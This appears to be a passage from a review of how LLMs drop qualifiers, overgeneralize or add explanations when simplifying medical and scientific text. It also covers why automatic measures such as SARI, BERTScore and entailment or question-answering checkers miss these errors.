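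Newer models also tend to shorten medical text, even when asked not to. In *Making Knowledge Accessible*, Githinji, Melliou and colleagues (2025) had two mid-sized open models, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen 2.5, adapt PLABA abstracts sentence by sentence, with a prompt that prohibited summarizing. Human writers had made the abstracts about 9% longer, but Mistral made them 17% shorter and Qwen 15% shorter. The study used only automatic scores, so it is unclear how much of the missing text was information rather than wordiness. In a radiology study where raters looked for particular terms, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on about a quarter of the anatomical terms (*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, 2026).

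## How dropped qualifiers and added explanations change the meaning

Most of the error counts so far include every loss or addition of information. But simplifying a trial abstract requires leaving some of it out, and a reader who has never heard of gout needs an explanation that the abstract doesn't contain. A proper error count has to separate the deletions and insertions that help a reader from those that mislead. Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) tried to define this distinction formally in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*.

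### Helpful changes and errors

Vendeville and colleagues break a text into facts, each made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (aspirin, reduces, risk of heart attack). As before, *S* is the set of facts in the source and *T* is the set in the simplified text. They add a third set, *I*, of facts that are important given the purpose of the simplification. The table sorts deleted and added facts by importance. The symbol "\" means "without those in".

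| | Important | Not important |
|---|---|---|
| In the source, missing from the simplified text | Loss of informative content (error): (*S* ∩ *I*) \ *T* | Summarization (harmless): *S* \ *I* \ *T* |
| New in the simplified text | Clarification (helpful): (*T* ∩ *I*) \ *S* | Out-of-scope generation (error): *T* \ *S* \ *I* |

One of their examples of out-of-scope generation begins with a source sentence about research on self-driving cars. The simplified version restates it correctly and then brings up KITT, the car from a television series with David Hasselhoff. The addition is related to the topic but doesn't help anyone understand the source. (The formula they print for this error is just *T* \ *I*, which would also catch unimportant source facts that a system merely kept. The table follows their verbal description, which covers only new facts.)

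Everything in this scheme depends on *I*. Vendeville and colleagues point out that a language learner may not need the technical details of a scientific paper, while a non-expert who wants to understand the paper may need them. They concede that both errors in the table need a fuller definition, based on what each audience requires. Until then, annotators have to use their own judgement.

The scheme also assumes that the source is entirely true and that every important fact is true. A false definition therefore never counts as clarification, even if the reader needed one. If a simplified text repeats a false claim from its source, the scheme does not count it as an error.

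### Claims that become too broad or too narrow

Other errors change only one part of a fact. Overgeneralization replaces a concept with a broader one, and overspecification replaces it with a narrower one. For example, overspecification can turn a study of how climate change affects wildlife into a study of how it affects polar bears.

Under the formal definition, replacing a concept with a broader one is an error only if the source fact does not imply the new fact. The PLABA writers' use of "lab test" for "nucleic acid amplification test" is therefore not an error, because anyone who had the specific test had a lab test. Similarly, a vaccine that prevents measles prevents a disease.

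Broadening the group of people is riskier. A vaccine that works in children may not work in adults. The paper's verbal definition is stricter than its formula because it requires the new claim to contradict the source, so it would exclude many widened medical claims. For example, a trial in children neither supports nor contradicts a claim about adults.

### From a true finding to a false one

Vendeville and colleagues illustrate overgeneralization with an invented study of aspirin. The source sentence reports that, in the study, aspirin made heart attacks less likely "in patients over 50" and made no difference to younger people. The simplified sentence is "It reduces the risk of heart attack." Four changes separate the two:

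1. "It" replaces "aspirin". This does no harm if the previous sentence named the drug.
2. "The study found" disappears and the verb moves from the past to the present tense, so the result of one study becomes a general fact about the drug.
3. "In patients over 50" disappears. If this were the only deletion, readers would still learn that aspirin did nothing for younger people, and could work out that the benefit was for older ones.
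4. The null result, meaning the finding of no effect, disappears. If this were the only deletion, the sentence would credit aspirin with a benefit in patients over 50, which is true but incomplete.

Either of the last two deletions is tolerable alone, but together they imply that everyone benefits. A 35-year-old who reads the simplified sentence will conclude that aspirin lowers their risk, although the study found that it doesn't at that age.

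A simplified sentence that drops "in people over 50" from the claim that aspirin reduces risk can be true on average and still mislead younger patients. Suppose half of a population is over 50 and aspirin cuts their risk from 10% to 8%, while the risk for younger people stays at 2%. The average risk falls from 6% to 5%, but nobody under 50 benefits, and patients usually read about a drug to find out what it would do for them.

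The example appears in the paper twice, once as an overgeneralization and once as a loss of informative content. It also fits the paper's definition of a faithfulness hallucination, a statement that contradicts the source. Under the scheme of Devaraj and colleagues, it would be a deletion and arguably also a substitution. Counts for these categories therefore overlap. An annotator who graded each deletion on its own could also rate both deletions as minor and miss the error.

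### How often annotators found each error

To measure how common these errors are, Vendeville and colleagues collected simplified sentences from the 2024 SimpleText contest, in which all the systems used LLMs. The sources were abstracts from several fields, including medicine, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. Ten annotators, including master's students in translation and technical writing, produced 2,659 annotations, each of which could carry several labels.

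| Label | Annotations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 820 | 30.84% |
| Loss of informative content | 520 | 19.56% |
| Out-of-scope generation | 418 | 15.72% |
| Contradicts the source | 360 | 13.54% |
| Overgeneralization | 306 | 11.51% |
| Off topic | 152 | 5.72% |
| Overspecification | 136 | 5.11% |
| Contradicts general knowledge | 23 | 0.86% |

The remaining 69.16% of annotations recorded at least one error, but some of these errors don't affect the meaning. Annotators marked punctuation or grammar slips, defined as errors that don't hinder comprehension, in 9% of cases, and random strings of words or numbers in 5%. The four labels for badly chosen deletions, additions and changes of scope cover 43.89% of annotations, which is a better estimate of how often the simplification itself went wrong.

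Even that estimate is uncertain, because the annotators often disagreed. Five of them labelled the same 104 sentences. For the simplification errors their kappa was 0.26, and all five agreed on only a quarter of the sentences. For the group that includes contradictions of the source, kappa was 0.02, close to chance. When the annotators saw a few sentences a second time, two gave the same answers as before, two did so in 78% of cases and one in 56%. The paper gives no separate figures for medicine, so none of these percentages is a rate for medical text.

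The SimpleText organizers reused the classification for their 2025 contest, which Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) describe in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*. For 2026 the organizers asked teams to sort errors into five other types: leaked instructions, ungrounded injection, generation failure, repetitive content and grounded overgeneration. These types concern text that a system adds or garbles, according to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*, and none covers a missing qualifier.

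### What goes missing from trial abstracts

*InfoLossQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) studied information loss in medical text only. GPT-4 simplified 104 abstracts of randomized controlled trials. Three linguistics students with experience annotating medical texts compared the simplified abstracts with the originals, with two students assigned to each abstract. Their task was to imagine a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial and look for missing information that the patient might want.

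The students described each loss as a question and an answer. The question had to make sense to someone who had read only the simplified text, and the answer had to supply the missing information in plain language. One abstract reports that cranking with the arms improved the function of the main artery in the upper arm, and improved it more when participants also received electrical stimulation of the lower limbs. GPT-4 simplified this to a claim that the exercise "can improve arm function" more with stimulation than without it. A student asked how the researchers had measured this, and answered that they had measured how far the arm's main artery widens. Most people would take better arm function to mean a stronger or more mobile arm, which the reported finding doesn't support.

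The abstract also states that the effect held for both single and repeated sessions, but GPT-4 left this out. The student asked, "On what timeframes does EMS [electrical stimulation] improve training?" The researchers would have rejected a question that asked about single and repeated sessions, because a reader of the simplified text has no reason to think the trial looked at both.

The students wrote 1,000 such pairs, nearly five per student for each abstract. They classed 25.9% of the losses as deletions, where the information was gone, and 74.1% as oversimplifications, where the text still mentioned it, but too vaguely. A system that looked only for missing sentences or phrases would overlook most of these losses.

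The methods section, which describes how the trial worked, accounted for 41.7% of the losses, and the conclusion for 3.5%. Methods sections are probably longer, and the researchers didn't adjust for length. Still, a reader of GPT-4's text will usually learn what the trial concluded but may not learn enough to judge whether the conclusion applies to them. Information that GPT-4 removed entirely was more likely to be a result or a reason than information it oversimplified. Questions about consequences made up 13.5% of the questions about deletions and 3.0% of those about oversimplifications.

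In these figures, every piece of missing information has equal weight, whatever its importance. "How many patients were in each group?" counts the same as "What type of mental illnesses are being studied?", although a patient needs to know the name of the illness and probably doesn't need the group sizes. Annotators also disagreed about what belongs in *I*, even with the same patient in mind. The two students who read each abstract agreed moderately on which sentences had lost information (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50) but seldom highlighted the same words. Trienes and colleagues did not test whether the questions and answers help actual patients.

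### LLM summaries that widen scientific claims

The most detailed evidence on overgeneralization comes from summaries, not simplifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten LLMs. Their prompts didn't ask for plain language. They looked for three ways of widening a claim:

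- A generic statement drops words such as "many" or "75%" and describes a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A change from the past to the present tense turns what happened in one sample into something that happens in general.
- A recommendation replaces a description, so that "patients benefited from the therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend the therapy".

One of the abstracts reported that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's version described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the doses, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of effect on body mass index. The conclusion quoted from the abstract doesn't mention safety.

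The table shows what percentage of 100 medical abstracts, and of newer models' summaries of them, contained at least one of these broad forms. Some models also received a prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
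| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, where each figure is the model's percentage minus the 20% for the original texts. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralization in every newer model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The paper's conclusion about the Claude models is a little too broad. Peters and Chin-Yee write that the tendency "was not observed" in them, because their summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet used the broad forms in twice as many texts as the original authors did. ChatGPT-4.5, which the paper lists among the models that overgeneralized, had almost the same percentage, but its difference from the abstracts was statistically significant.

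Only 20 of the 100 original medical abstracts contained a broad form, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals, so the models had more room to overgeneralize the medical ones. Medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, and a system that rewrites their abstracts in the style of ordinary scientific prose will widen the claims without inventing anything.

### Comparison with human summaries

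Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM and human summaries of the same 100 clinical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarize research for other doctors. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad claims, but the LLM summaries did. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the LLM summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

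The paper's abstract describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as LLM summaries being "nearly five times more likely" than human ones to contain broad claims, which overstates the difference. An odds ratio compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For common events it is much larger than the ratio of the chances. For LLaMA 3.3, the odds ratio against the original abstracts was 39, but 89 out of 100 medical summaries contained a broad claim, compared with 20 out of 100 abstracts, which is about four and a half times as often. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 68% of the LLM summaries did, a little over twice as often.

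The comparison also included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which had overgeneralized least. The human authors were experts writing for experts. People who write for the public may widen claims more, as the Newsela editor did with the fourth-graders and the Cochrane author did with the surgical needles.

The criteria are also purely linguistic. "Bariatric surgery was associated with" fewer cancers counts as a restricted claim and "is associated with" fewer cancers as a broad one, even if later studies justify the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad claims are often warranted and that they didn't check which ones were. Their percentages therefore measure departures from the source, not false statements. The classification was reliable. A third coder, who didn't know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them and agreed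 closely with the two main coders (a kappa of at least 0.79).

Prompting a model for short sentences and common words probably makes it more likely to drop doses, durations and subgroups, but no one appears to have measured how much.

### How readers take an unqualified claim

"It reduces the risk of heart attack" could mean for everyone, for most people or for some, so whether the sentence misleads depends partly on which meaning readers choose. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology and biomedicine. Each person rated 18 one-sentence findings, some generic ("Statins reduce the risk…"), some in the past tense and some hedged with words such as "might" or "the study suggests". The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

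Generic claims scored 0.36 points higher than past-tense claims and 0.30 higher than hedged claims on a five-point scale of how broadly a claim applies, from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Laypeople rated generic claims 0.32 points higher than psychologists did and 0.48 higher than biomedical researchers did. ChatGPT-5's ratings of these claims were 0.25 points higher than laypeople's, and DeepSeek's were 0.53 higher.

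The differences between expert and lay readers are modest, but they matter for writing and judging simplified text. An expert who writes "statins reduce the risk" may have in mind limits that a lay reader won't think of, and an expert who grades the sentence may underestimate how misleading it is. Keeping the past tense may also protect lay readers less than it protects experts. When a sentence changed from the generic form to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings by 0.49 points more than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers by 0.24 points more. Most of the laypeople in the sample had an undergraduate degree, so the study doesn't show how people with less education read these sentences.

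When asked how best to report a significant finding of medium size, 64% of human participants chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose an unqualified generic statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time. One reason it gave was that hedging makes the practical meaning harder for non-experts to interpret. DeepSeek usually chose "this study suggests", as people did.

Sometimes a qualifier is already missing from the text being simplified. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, an LLM rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The study used one LLM and a small set of journals from one publisher. If the pattern is general, a simplification that is faithful to an abstract can still express more certainty than the researchers did in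 their discussion section.

### Explanations that editors add

*Elaborative Simplification* (Srikanth and Li, 2020) is the first systematic study of insertions that help the reader. It defines an elaboration as a sentence in the simplified document with content that is not in the original. A detail moved from elsewhere in the original therefore doesn't count.

One study searched the simplest versions of 1,042 Newsela articles for elaborations. A program compared their 54,892 sentences with the originals and found no match for 6,207. Crowd workers checked 4,178 of these and confirmed only 1,299 (31%) as elaborations, which is a reason for caution about counts of additions that rely on matching alone. If the same share holds for the unchecked sentences, elaborations make up about 3.5% of the simplified sentences, or roughly two per article. The true figure is higher, because the program will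 have wrongly matched some elaborations with source sentences.

The annotators rated how closely each elaboration was tied to its article, and found 406 with low specificity, 423 with medium and 470 with high. The elaborations range from simple definitions, which are the least specific, to conclusions about the article's own subject. An article about Egyptian mummies gained both kinds when it was simplified. In the original, a researcher explains that some mummies still have arteries and that scientists can sometimes tell whether these had hardened. The simplified version adds that an artery "is a tube that moves blood through the body", a definition that would fit any article. It then adds that the artery "could show if the person had been healthy or not", a conclusion that makes sense only in this article.

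The definition is correct. The other addition replaces hardened arteries, one sign of one kind of disease, with health in general. It is meant to spell out what the original implies, but it overgeneralizes. Elaborations with high specificity are more likely than definitions to introduce this error, because the writer has to draw a conclusion from the source.

A definition can also be wrong. The simplified version of a Newsela article about animals that mimic other species states that natural selection "means that animals that can change will survive". This is a common misunderstanding. Natural selection changes populations over generations as animals with useful traits leave more offspring, and no individual animal has to change. Comparing the simplified version with the original won't reveal the mistake if the original doesn't define the term.

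Srikanth and Li then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to write elaborations. For the same passage, one version of the system defined natural selection as a rule that animals survive better the more closely they resemble other animals, apparently by turning the article's topic into a definition. Human judges chose the best elaborations for being coherent, on topic and plausible, but didn't check whether they were true. Srikanth and Li acknowledge that their methods don't account for factuality, and suggest that a system would need to look up outside information to write the more specific elaborations. Current LLMs can draw on far more information than GPT-2 could, but they still have to identify what a reader needs to know and whether the source supports it.

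### Explanations in medical summaries

In medicine, explanations take up much more of the text. *PlainQAFact* (You and Guo, 2025) introduces PlainFact, a dataset built from the 200 Cochrane plain language summaries that scored as most readable. Annotators with biomedical degrees compared each of the 2,740 sentences with the abstract and labelled it a simplification if its content came from the abstract, or an explanation if it added something. They also recorded each sentence's purpose.

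| Purpose | Explaining sentences | Simplifying sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 533 | 329 |
| Method or result | 512 | 1,107 |
| Definition | 82 | 44 |
| Example | 10 | 3 |
| Other | 76 | 44 |
| Total | 1,213 | 1,527 |

Explanatory sentences make up 44% of the sentences in the summaries. The annotators linked 417 of them to a related sentence in the abstract. The other 796 (66% of the explanatory sentences and 29% of all summary sentences) have no counterpart there. This fits an earlier finding by Bakker and Kamps, whose matching program found no source for half of the sentences in a different set of Cochrane summaries, though it probably missed some matches.

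Of the explanatory sentences, 7% are definitions and 42% describe methods or results. Many of those methods and results probably come from the full review, which Cochrane authors use to write the summary.

Explaining is hard to distinguish from simplifying. Two annotators labelled each sentence and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.43), with a third person settling disagreements. They often disagreed about whether a sentence that spelled out something in the abstract added information or reworded it, so the percentages are approximate. You and Guo also assumed that all the summaries were accurate, because the review authors had written them, but the same publisher's summary on surgical needles contains a wrongly converted confidence interval.

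### What to check an addition against

One sentence in PlainFact explains that gout comes from crystals that form in the joints when there is too much uric acid in the blood. The source abstract does not contain this explanation, so a checker who relied on the abstract alone would have to mark it as unsupported, just as they would an invented side effect. A checker with a medical textbook would be able to confirm the explanation and might also find that the side effect is false.

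Annotators need medical knowledge to check a simplified text against it. The translation students who annotated texts for Vendeville and colleagues marked only 0.86% of cases as contradicting general knowledge. The medical students in the study by Joseph and colleagues found false or misleading additions in almost a third of GPT-4's summaries. The studies differ in their texts, systems and units, but part of the gap may be because the translation students could not recognize a plausible mistake about a drug or a mobile network.

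Medical knowledge isn't enough to catch these errors either. A checker has to compare the simplified text with the source, because a statement can be true in general and still misreport the study. Suppose a system simplifies the aspirin study and adds, "Aspirin helps prevent heart attacks." A textbook might support this for some patients, but readers of the summary would take it as the study's result, and the study found no effect in people under 50.

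A simplified sentence can explain a term correctly and still leave out important information. One abstract described a trial that compared dexamethasone plus diclofenac with diclofenac alone after the removal of "third molars". Llama-2 wrote that the study looked at how well the two medicines "worked together" after the removal of wisdom teeth. Joseph and colleagues use this as an example of a correct explanation, since third molars are wisdom teeth. But the sentence no longer mentions the patients who received diclofenac alone, so a reader can't tell what the combination was compared with.

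You and Guo found that their automatic checker judged explaining sentences more accurately when it could use medical reference texts as well as the abstract. The 512 explaining sentences about methods and results are still a problem, because a textbook doesn't record how many people took part in a particular review or what happened to them. The abstract may not either, so a checker would need the full review.

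## Why automatic measures miss these errors

Comparing simplified text with its source by hand is slow and, in medicine, needs trained readers, so developers mostly score their systems automatically. Every automatic measure compares the simplified text with something else, such as a reference, the source or a medical textbook, so it can miss errors that have little effect on that comparison.

### SARI

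SARI, the most common measure in simplification research, needs the source, the system's output and at least one reference. A program lists the words in each text, along with every sequence of up to four words. It then works out which of these the system kept, added and deleted, and does the same for the reference. As *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* describes the calculation, each of the three operations gets an F1 score, and SARI is the average of the three, usually reported out of 100. F1 combines precision and recall:

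F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For additions, precision is the share of the system's additions that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's additions that also appear in the system's output.

Suppose the source is "The shelter houses 100 cats and 200 dogs" and the reference is "The shelter has 100 cats and 200 dogs." The table shows scores for two possible outputs, based on single words only.

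| Output | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The shelter has 200 cats and 200 dogs" | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 86 |
| "The shelter keeps 100 cats and 200 dogs" | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 67 |

The false sentence scores higher because it happens to use the same verb as the reference. Including the longer sequences narrows the gap to 68 against 67, but the scores still don't distinguish the false sentence from the true one.

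Devaraj and colleagues compared SARI scores with their error severity labels using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two rankings are unrelated. If SARI reflected accuracy, higher scores would go with less severe errors, and the correlations would be clearly negative. Across the eight combinations of system and corpus, the correlation with deletion severity ranged from −0.28 (EditNTS on Wikilarge) to 0.27 (Dress on Newsela), and the correlation with substitution severity ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. The positive values mean that, for some systems, sentences with higher SARI scores tended to have worse errors.

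One reason is that SARI treats the reference as correct. If a Newsela editor dropped the main idea of a sentence, a system that drops it too gets a higher score. Even drastic cuts lower the score only slightly. The Writerslogic team's whole-abstract system shortened abstracts to 28% of their length, which the team considered too short to preserve the facts. It scored 43.96, only 3.5 points below the team's sentence-by-sentence system, which had the highest SARI of any sentence-level entry in the 2026 SimpleText contest.

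SARI can also stay high when a system adds a lot of material. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2*, aligned each output with its source and counted any sentences left over at the end. One system had left-over sentences in 538 of 666 abstracts (81%) and still had a SARI score of 42.9, among the highest of the runs compared. The organizers conclude that simplification measures are "immune" to such additions. In two pairs of sentence-level runs, the run with fewer left-over sentences scored about ten points higher, but at most 5% of the outputs in those runs had any, too few to explain the gap.

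### Similarity to the source

Other measures compare the output directly with the source, without a reference. The simplest is Jaccard similarity, which Xu and colleagues used to match Newsela sentences. It is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. The table shows this score for the examples that Devaraj and colleagues invented and for one accurate simplification.

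| Source | Change | Simplified | Shared / all words | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday I bought a bagel | Deletion | I bought it | 2 / 6 | 0.33 |
| I went on a trip last week | Insertion | I went on a trip to Alaska last week | 7 / 9 | 0.78 |
| The shelter houses 100 cats and 200 dogs | Substitution | The shelter houses 200 cats and 200 dogs | 7 / 8 | 0.875 |
| He had a myocardial infarction | None | He had a heart attack | 3 / 7 | 0.43 |

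Deleting information removes many words at once, so the score drops sharply, but changing the number of cats replaces only one word in eight. The accurate sentence about the heart attack replaces two words, so it scores half as much as the false one about the cats.

Embedding measures were meant to recognize that expressions such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" have similar meanings. An embedding represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, so that expressions used in similar contexts get similar lists. Two lists are usually compared by treating them as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Older methods average the embeddings of all the words in a sentence, while Sentence-BERT produces one embedding for the whole sentence. BERTScore matches each word in one text with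 the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities in both directions. These measures rate "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as similar, but they also rate "100" and "200" as similar, because people use both numbers in the same kinds of sentences.

Devaraj and colleagues compared their labels with five similarity measures and two models designed to detect inconsistencies, FactCC and DAE. A good similarity score should fall as errors get worse, so its correlations with the labels should be negative. FactCC and DAE give the probability of an inconsistency, so their correlations should be positive.

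| Measure | Deletion | Insertion | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | −0.695 | −0.385 | −0.101 |
| Averaged GloVe embeddings | −0.620 | −0.315 | −0.066 |
| Averaged ELMo embeddings | −0.582 | −0.325 | −0.065 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.724 | −0.375 | −0.182 |
| BERTScore | −0.748 | −0.400 | −0.125 |
| FactCC | 0.418 | 0.311 | 0.165 |
| DAE (least supported link) | 0.217 | 0.109 | 0.277 |

BERTScore tracks deletion closely but hardly tracks substitution. Counting shared words tracks deletion nearly as well, so these measures probably reflect mostly how much text was removed.

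Unreliable labels explain part of the weak result for substitution, since the annotators agreed poorly on that category. A standard correction for the reliability of three combined annotators suggests that even a perfect measure could reach only about 0.65 for substitution, compared with 0.92 for deletion. These ceilings are rough, but BERTScore reaches about four-fifths of the deletion ceiling and only a fifth of the substitution ceiling, a difference that label noise can't explain.

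### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. FactCC is a version of the language model BERT trained on artificially corrupted sentences to classify a pair of texts as consistent or not. DAE breaks the output into grammatical links between pairs of words and estimates whether the source supports each one. If the output changes "100 cats" to "200 cats", the source doesn't support the link between "200" and "cats". This may be why DAE correlates better with substitution than any other measure in the table.

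Deletions are a problem for this approach because a shortened sentence usually still follows from its source. For example, anyone who bought a bagel yesterday bought something, so "I bought it" passes. Checking in the other direction, from the simplified text to the source, would catch this omission, but it would also flag every harmless deletion. FactCC does correlate moderately with deletion (0.418), perhaps because heavily cut sentences are often reworded or garbled as well.

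Devaraj and colleagues also trained their own detector. They collected labels for 1,004 more sentence pairs and fine-tuned RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, as three classifiers, one for each kind of change. They had few real insertions and substitutions to train on, so they generated about 10,000 artificial ones. To make an insertion, they cut phrases from a source sentence, then treated the shortened version as the source and the original as the simplification. To make a substitution, they changed numbers, negated statements or had BERT replace words. The table gives the number of real training examples at each severity level and the classifier's F1 score, out of 100.

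| Change | Level 1 examples | Level 1 F1 | Level 2 examples | Level 2 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 356 | 57.1 | 204 | 52.1 |
| Insertion | 104 | 36.6 | 40 | 30.4 |
| Substitution | 110 | 19.8 | 33 | 9.5 |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 9.5 would mean that the classifier found about one in ten of the worst substitutions and that about nine in ten of the cases it flagged were wrong. Scarce examples only partly explain the low score, because the insertion classifier had a similar number of examples and did far better. Without the artificial errors, both classifiers scored near zero on at least one of the two levels.

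These tests used output from systems built before 2022. Vendeville and colleagues tested six measures, including FactCC, BERTScore and LENS (a model trained on human ratings of simplified text), on their 2,659 annotations of LLM simplifications. For each type of error they report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a measure ranks the faulty sentences above the others. Random guessing would score about the share of sentences with the error, so the table shows that share alongside the best result.

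| Error | Share of sentences | Best score | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | 0.196 | 0.225 | LENS |
| Out-of-scope generation | 0.157 | 0.249 | FactCC |
| Contradicts the source | 0.135 | 0.170 | FactCC |
| Overgeneralization | 0.115 | 0.187 | LENS |
| Off topic | 0.057 | 0.150 | FactCC |
| Overspecification | 0.051 | 0.056 | FactCC |

The measures do best on off-topic text and out-of-scope additions, which add unfamiliar words. For lost content and overspecification, even the best measure is barely better than guessing. The annotators disagreed so often about these labels that no measure could have scored very well, but the results still give developers little reason to use any of the six measures to find a particular kind of error.

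Vendeville and colleagues also tested whether each measure could separate sentences with any error from those with none. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, FactCC scored 0.68, two question-answering measures scored 0.51 and 0.52, and BERTScore scored 0.23. BERTScore's result is so far below 0.5 that it must have ranked the sentences quite consistently in the wrong order, though Vendeville and colleagues interpret it as a sign of limited ability. Reversing the scale would give 0.77, the best result of the six. The calculation may have treated high similarity as a sign of error, in which case the scores for individual error types also understate BERTScore's ability.

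### Detecting overgeneration

In 2025, SimpleText ran a contest on overgeneration, a kind of insertion in which a system produces text beyond the simplified version of its source. In the organizers' example, a system simplified an abstract about enlarging digital images and ended by claiming that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems". The organizers explain that a model working sentence by sentence simplifies its sentence and then adds a likely continuation, because it has no access to the real one. Of the 36 entries from 2024, 17 added whole spurious sentences for at least a tenth of the inputs.

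The teams had to mark each sentence as spurious or not, in one round with the source and in another without it. The best F1 scores were 0.99 with the source and 0.95 without it. The organizers call the results encouraging, and note that the second may partly reflect how common spurious sentences were in the data. In fact, about 90% of the test sentences had the spurious label, so a program that flagged everything would score

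2 × 0.90 × 1 / (0.90 + 1) ≈ 0.95.

One entry in the round without sources came very close to doing this. It had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.91, and it tied for the highest F1. It scored 0.55 on the measure where 0.5 is chance, and no listed entry in that round scored above 0.70 on that measure.

With the source, the best systems scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on that measure, so they could tell the two groups of sentences apart. But the labels came from a program that marked a sentence as spurious if more than 10% of its words couldn't be aligned with the source. A system with access to the source could learn to repeat that comparison. The rule also labels ordinary rewording as spurious, since three new words in a sentence of 20 are enough. On average, 27% of the words in Newsela's references do not come from the source sentence, so the rule would probably label a typical reference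 spurious. High scores on this task are therefore weak evidence that a system can find false statements.

In the contest's other detection task, teams had to identify the type of error, using human annotations from Vendeville and colleagues. The best F1 was 0.76 for recognizing error-free sentences, but 0.37 for badly chosen deletions, additions and changes of scope, and 0.30 for wrong or off-topic information. The teams had trained their systems on artificial errors, which probably differ from those LLMs make.

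For the 2026 contest, which covered only added or garbled text, the Writerslogic team fine-tuned an entailment model on 350,000 labelled pairs of a generated sentence and the most relevant source sentence. Its F1 for whole documents was 0.808, behind AIIR Lab's 0.820. It had scored 0.922 on the development data, so some of what the model learned did not carry over to new texts. In a simpler version of the detector, the most useful features were the share of words that do not appear in the source and the position of the sentence, which helps because overgeneration tends to continue once it starts. These features help to find invented paragraphs but are of little use for a sentence that keeps the source's words and drops "in patients over 50".

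### Questions and answers

Other measures compare the texts by question answering. A program picks out phrases in the simplified text, writes a question that each phrase answers, and has a model answer the same questions from the source. From the altered sentence about the shelter, it might produce the question "How many cats does the shelter house?" The simplified text gives 200 and the source gives 100, so the answers conflict and the score falls. This method works well for substitutions. It misses deletions because "I bought it" doesn't lead to a question about a bagel, although some measures, such as QuestEval, also write questions from the source and check whether the simplified text can answer them.

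Correct explanations cause the opposite problem, since the source can't answer questions about a definition it doesn't contain. You and Guo designed PlainQAFact for medical summaries with this in mind. It works in six steps:

1. A classifier labels each sentence of the summary as a simplification of the abstract or an added explanation.
2. For explanations, a search program retrieves relevant passages from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
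3. An LLM picks out key phrases in the sentence, and another model writes questions to which they are the answers.
4. A filter discards questions that the summary itself cannot answer.
5. A question-answering model answers the rest from the abstract alone if the sentence is a simplification, or from the abstract and the retrieved passages if it is an explanation.
6. BERTScore compares these answers with the original phrases.

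The summary's score is the average of its sentence scores, (*s* × *n*ₛ + *e* × *n*ₑ) / (*n*ₛ + *n*ₑ), where *s* and *e* are the average scores of the simplifying and explaining sentences, and *n*ₛ and *n*ₑ are how many there are of each.

To test the measure, You and Guo took the 200 Cochrane summaries in PlainFact, had GPT-4o make every sentence false, and checked how well each measure separated the true summaries from the false ones. In the table, 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The last column shows results on FareBio, a set of plain language summaries written by seven LLMs, which contains errors the models made themselves.

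| Measure | Whole summaries | Explanations only | FareBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 83.3 | 66.1 |
| QAFactEval (questions, no outside sources) | 96.4 | 79.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2 | 88.7 | 75.7 |
| DAE | 51.7 | – | 53.4 |

Treating explanations separately gave no advantage over QAFactEval on whole summaries. On explanations alone it gave a four-point advantage, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The clearest evidence that outside sources help comes from PlainQAFact, which scored 72.7 on explanatory sentences with the abstract alone and 81.0 with the reference works added.

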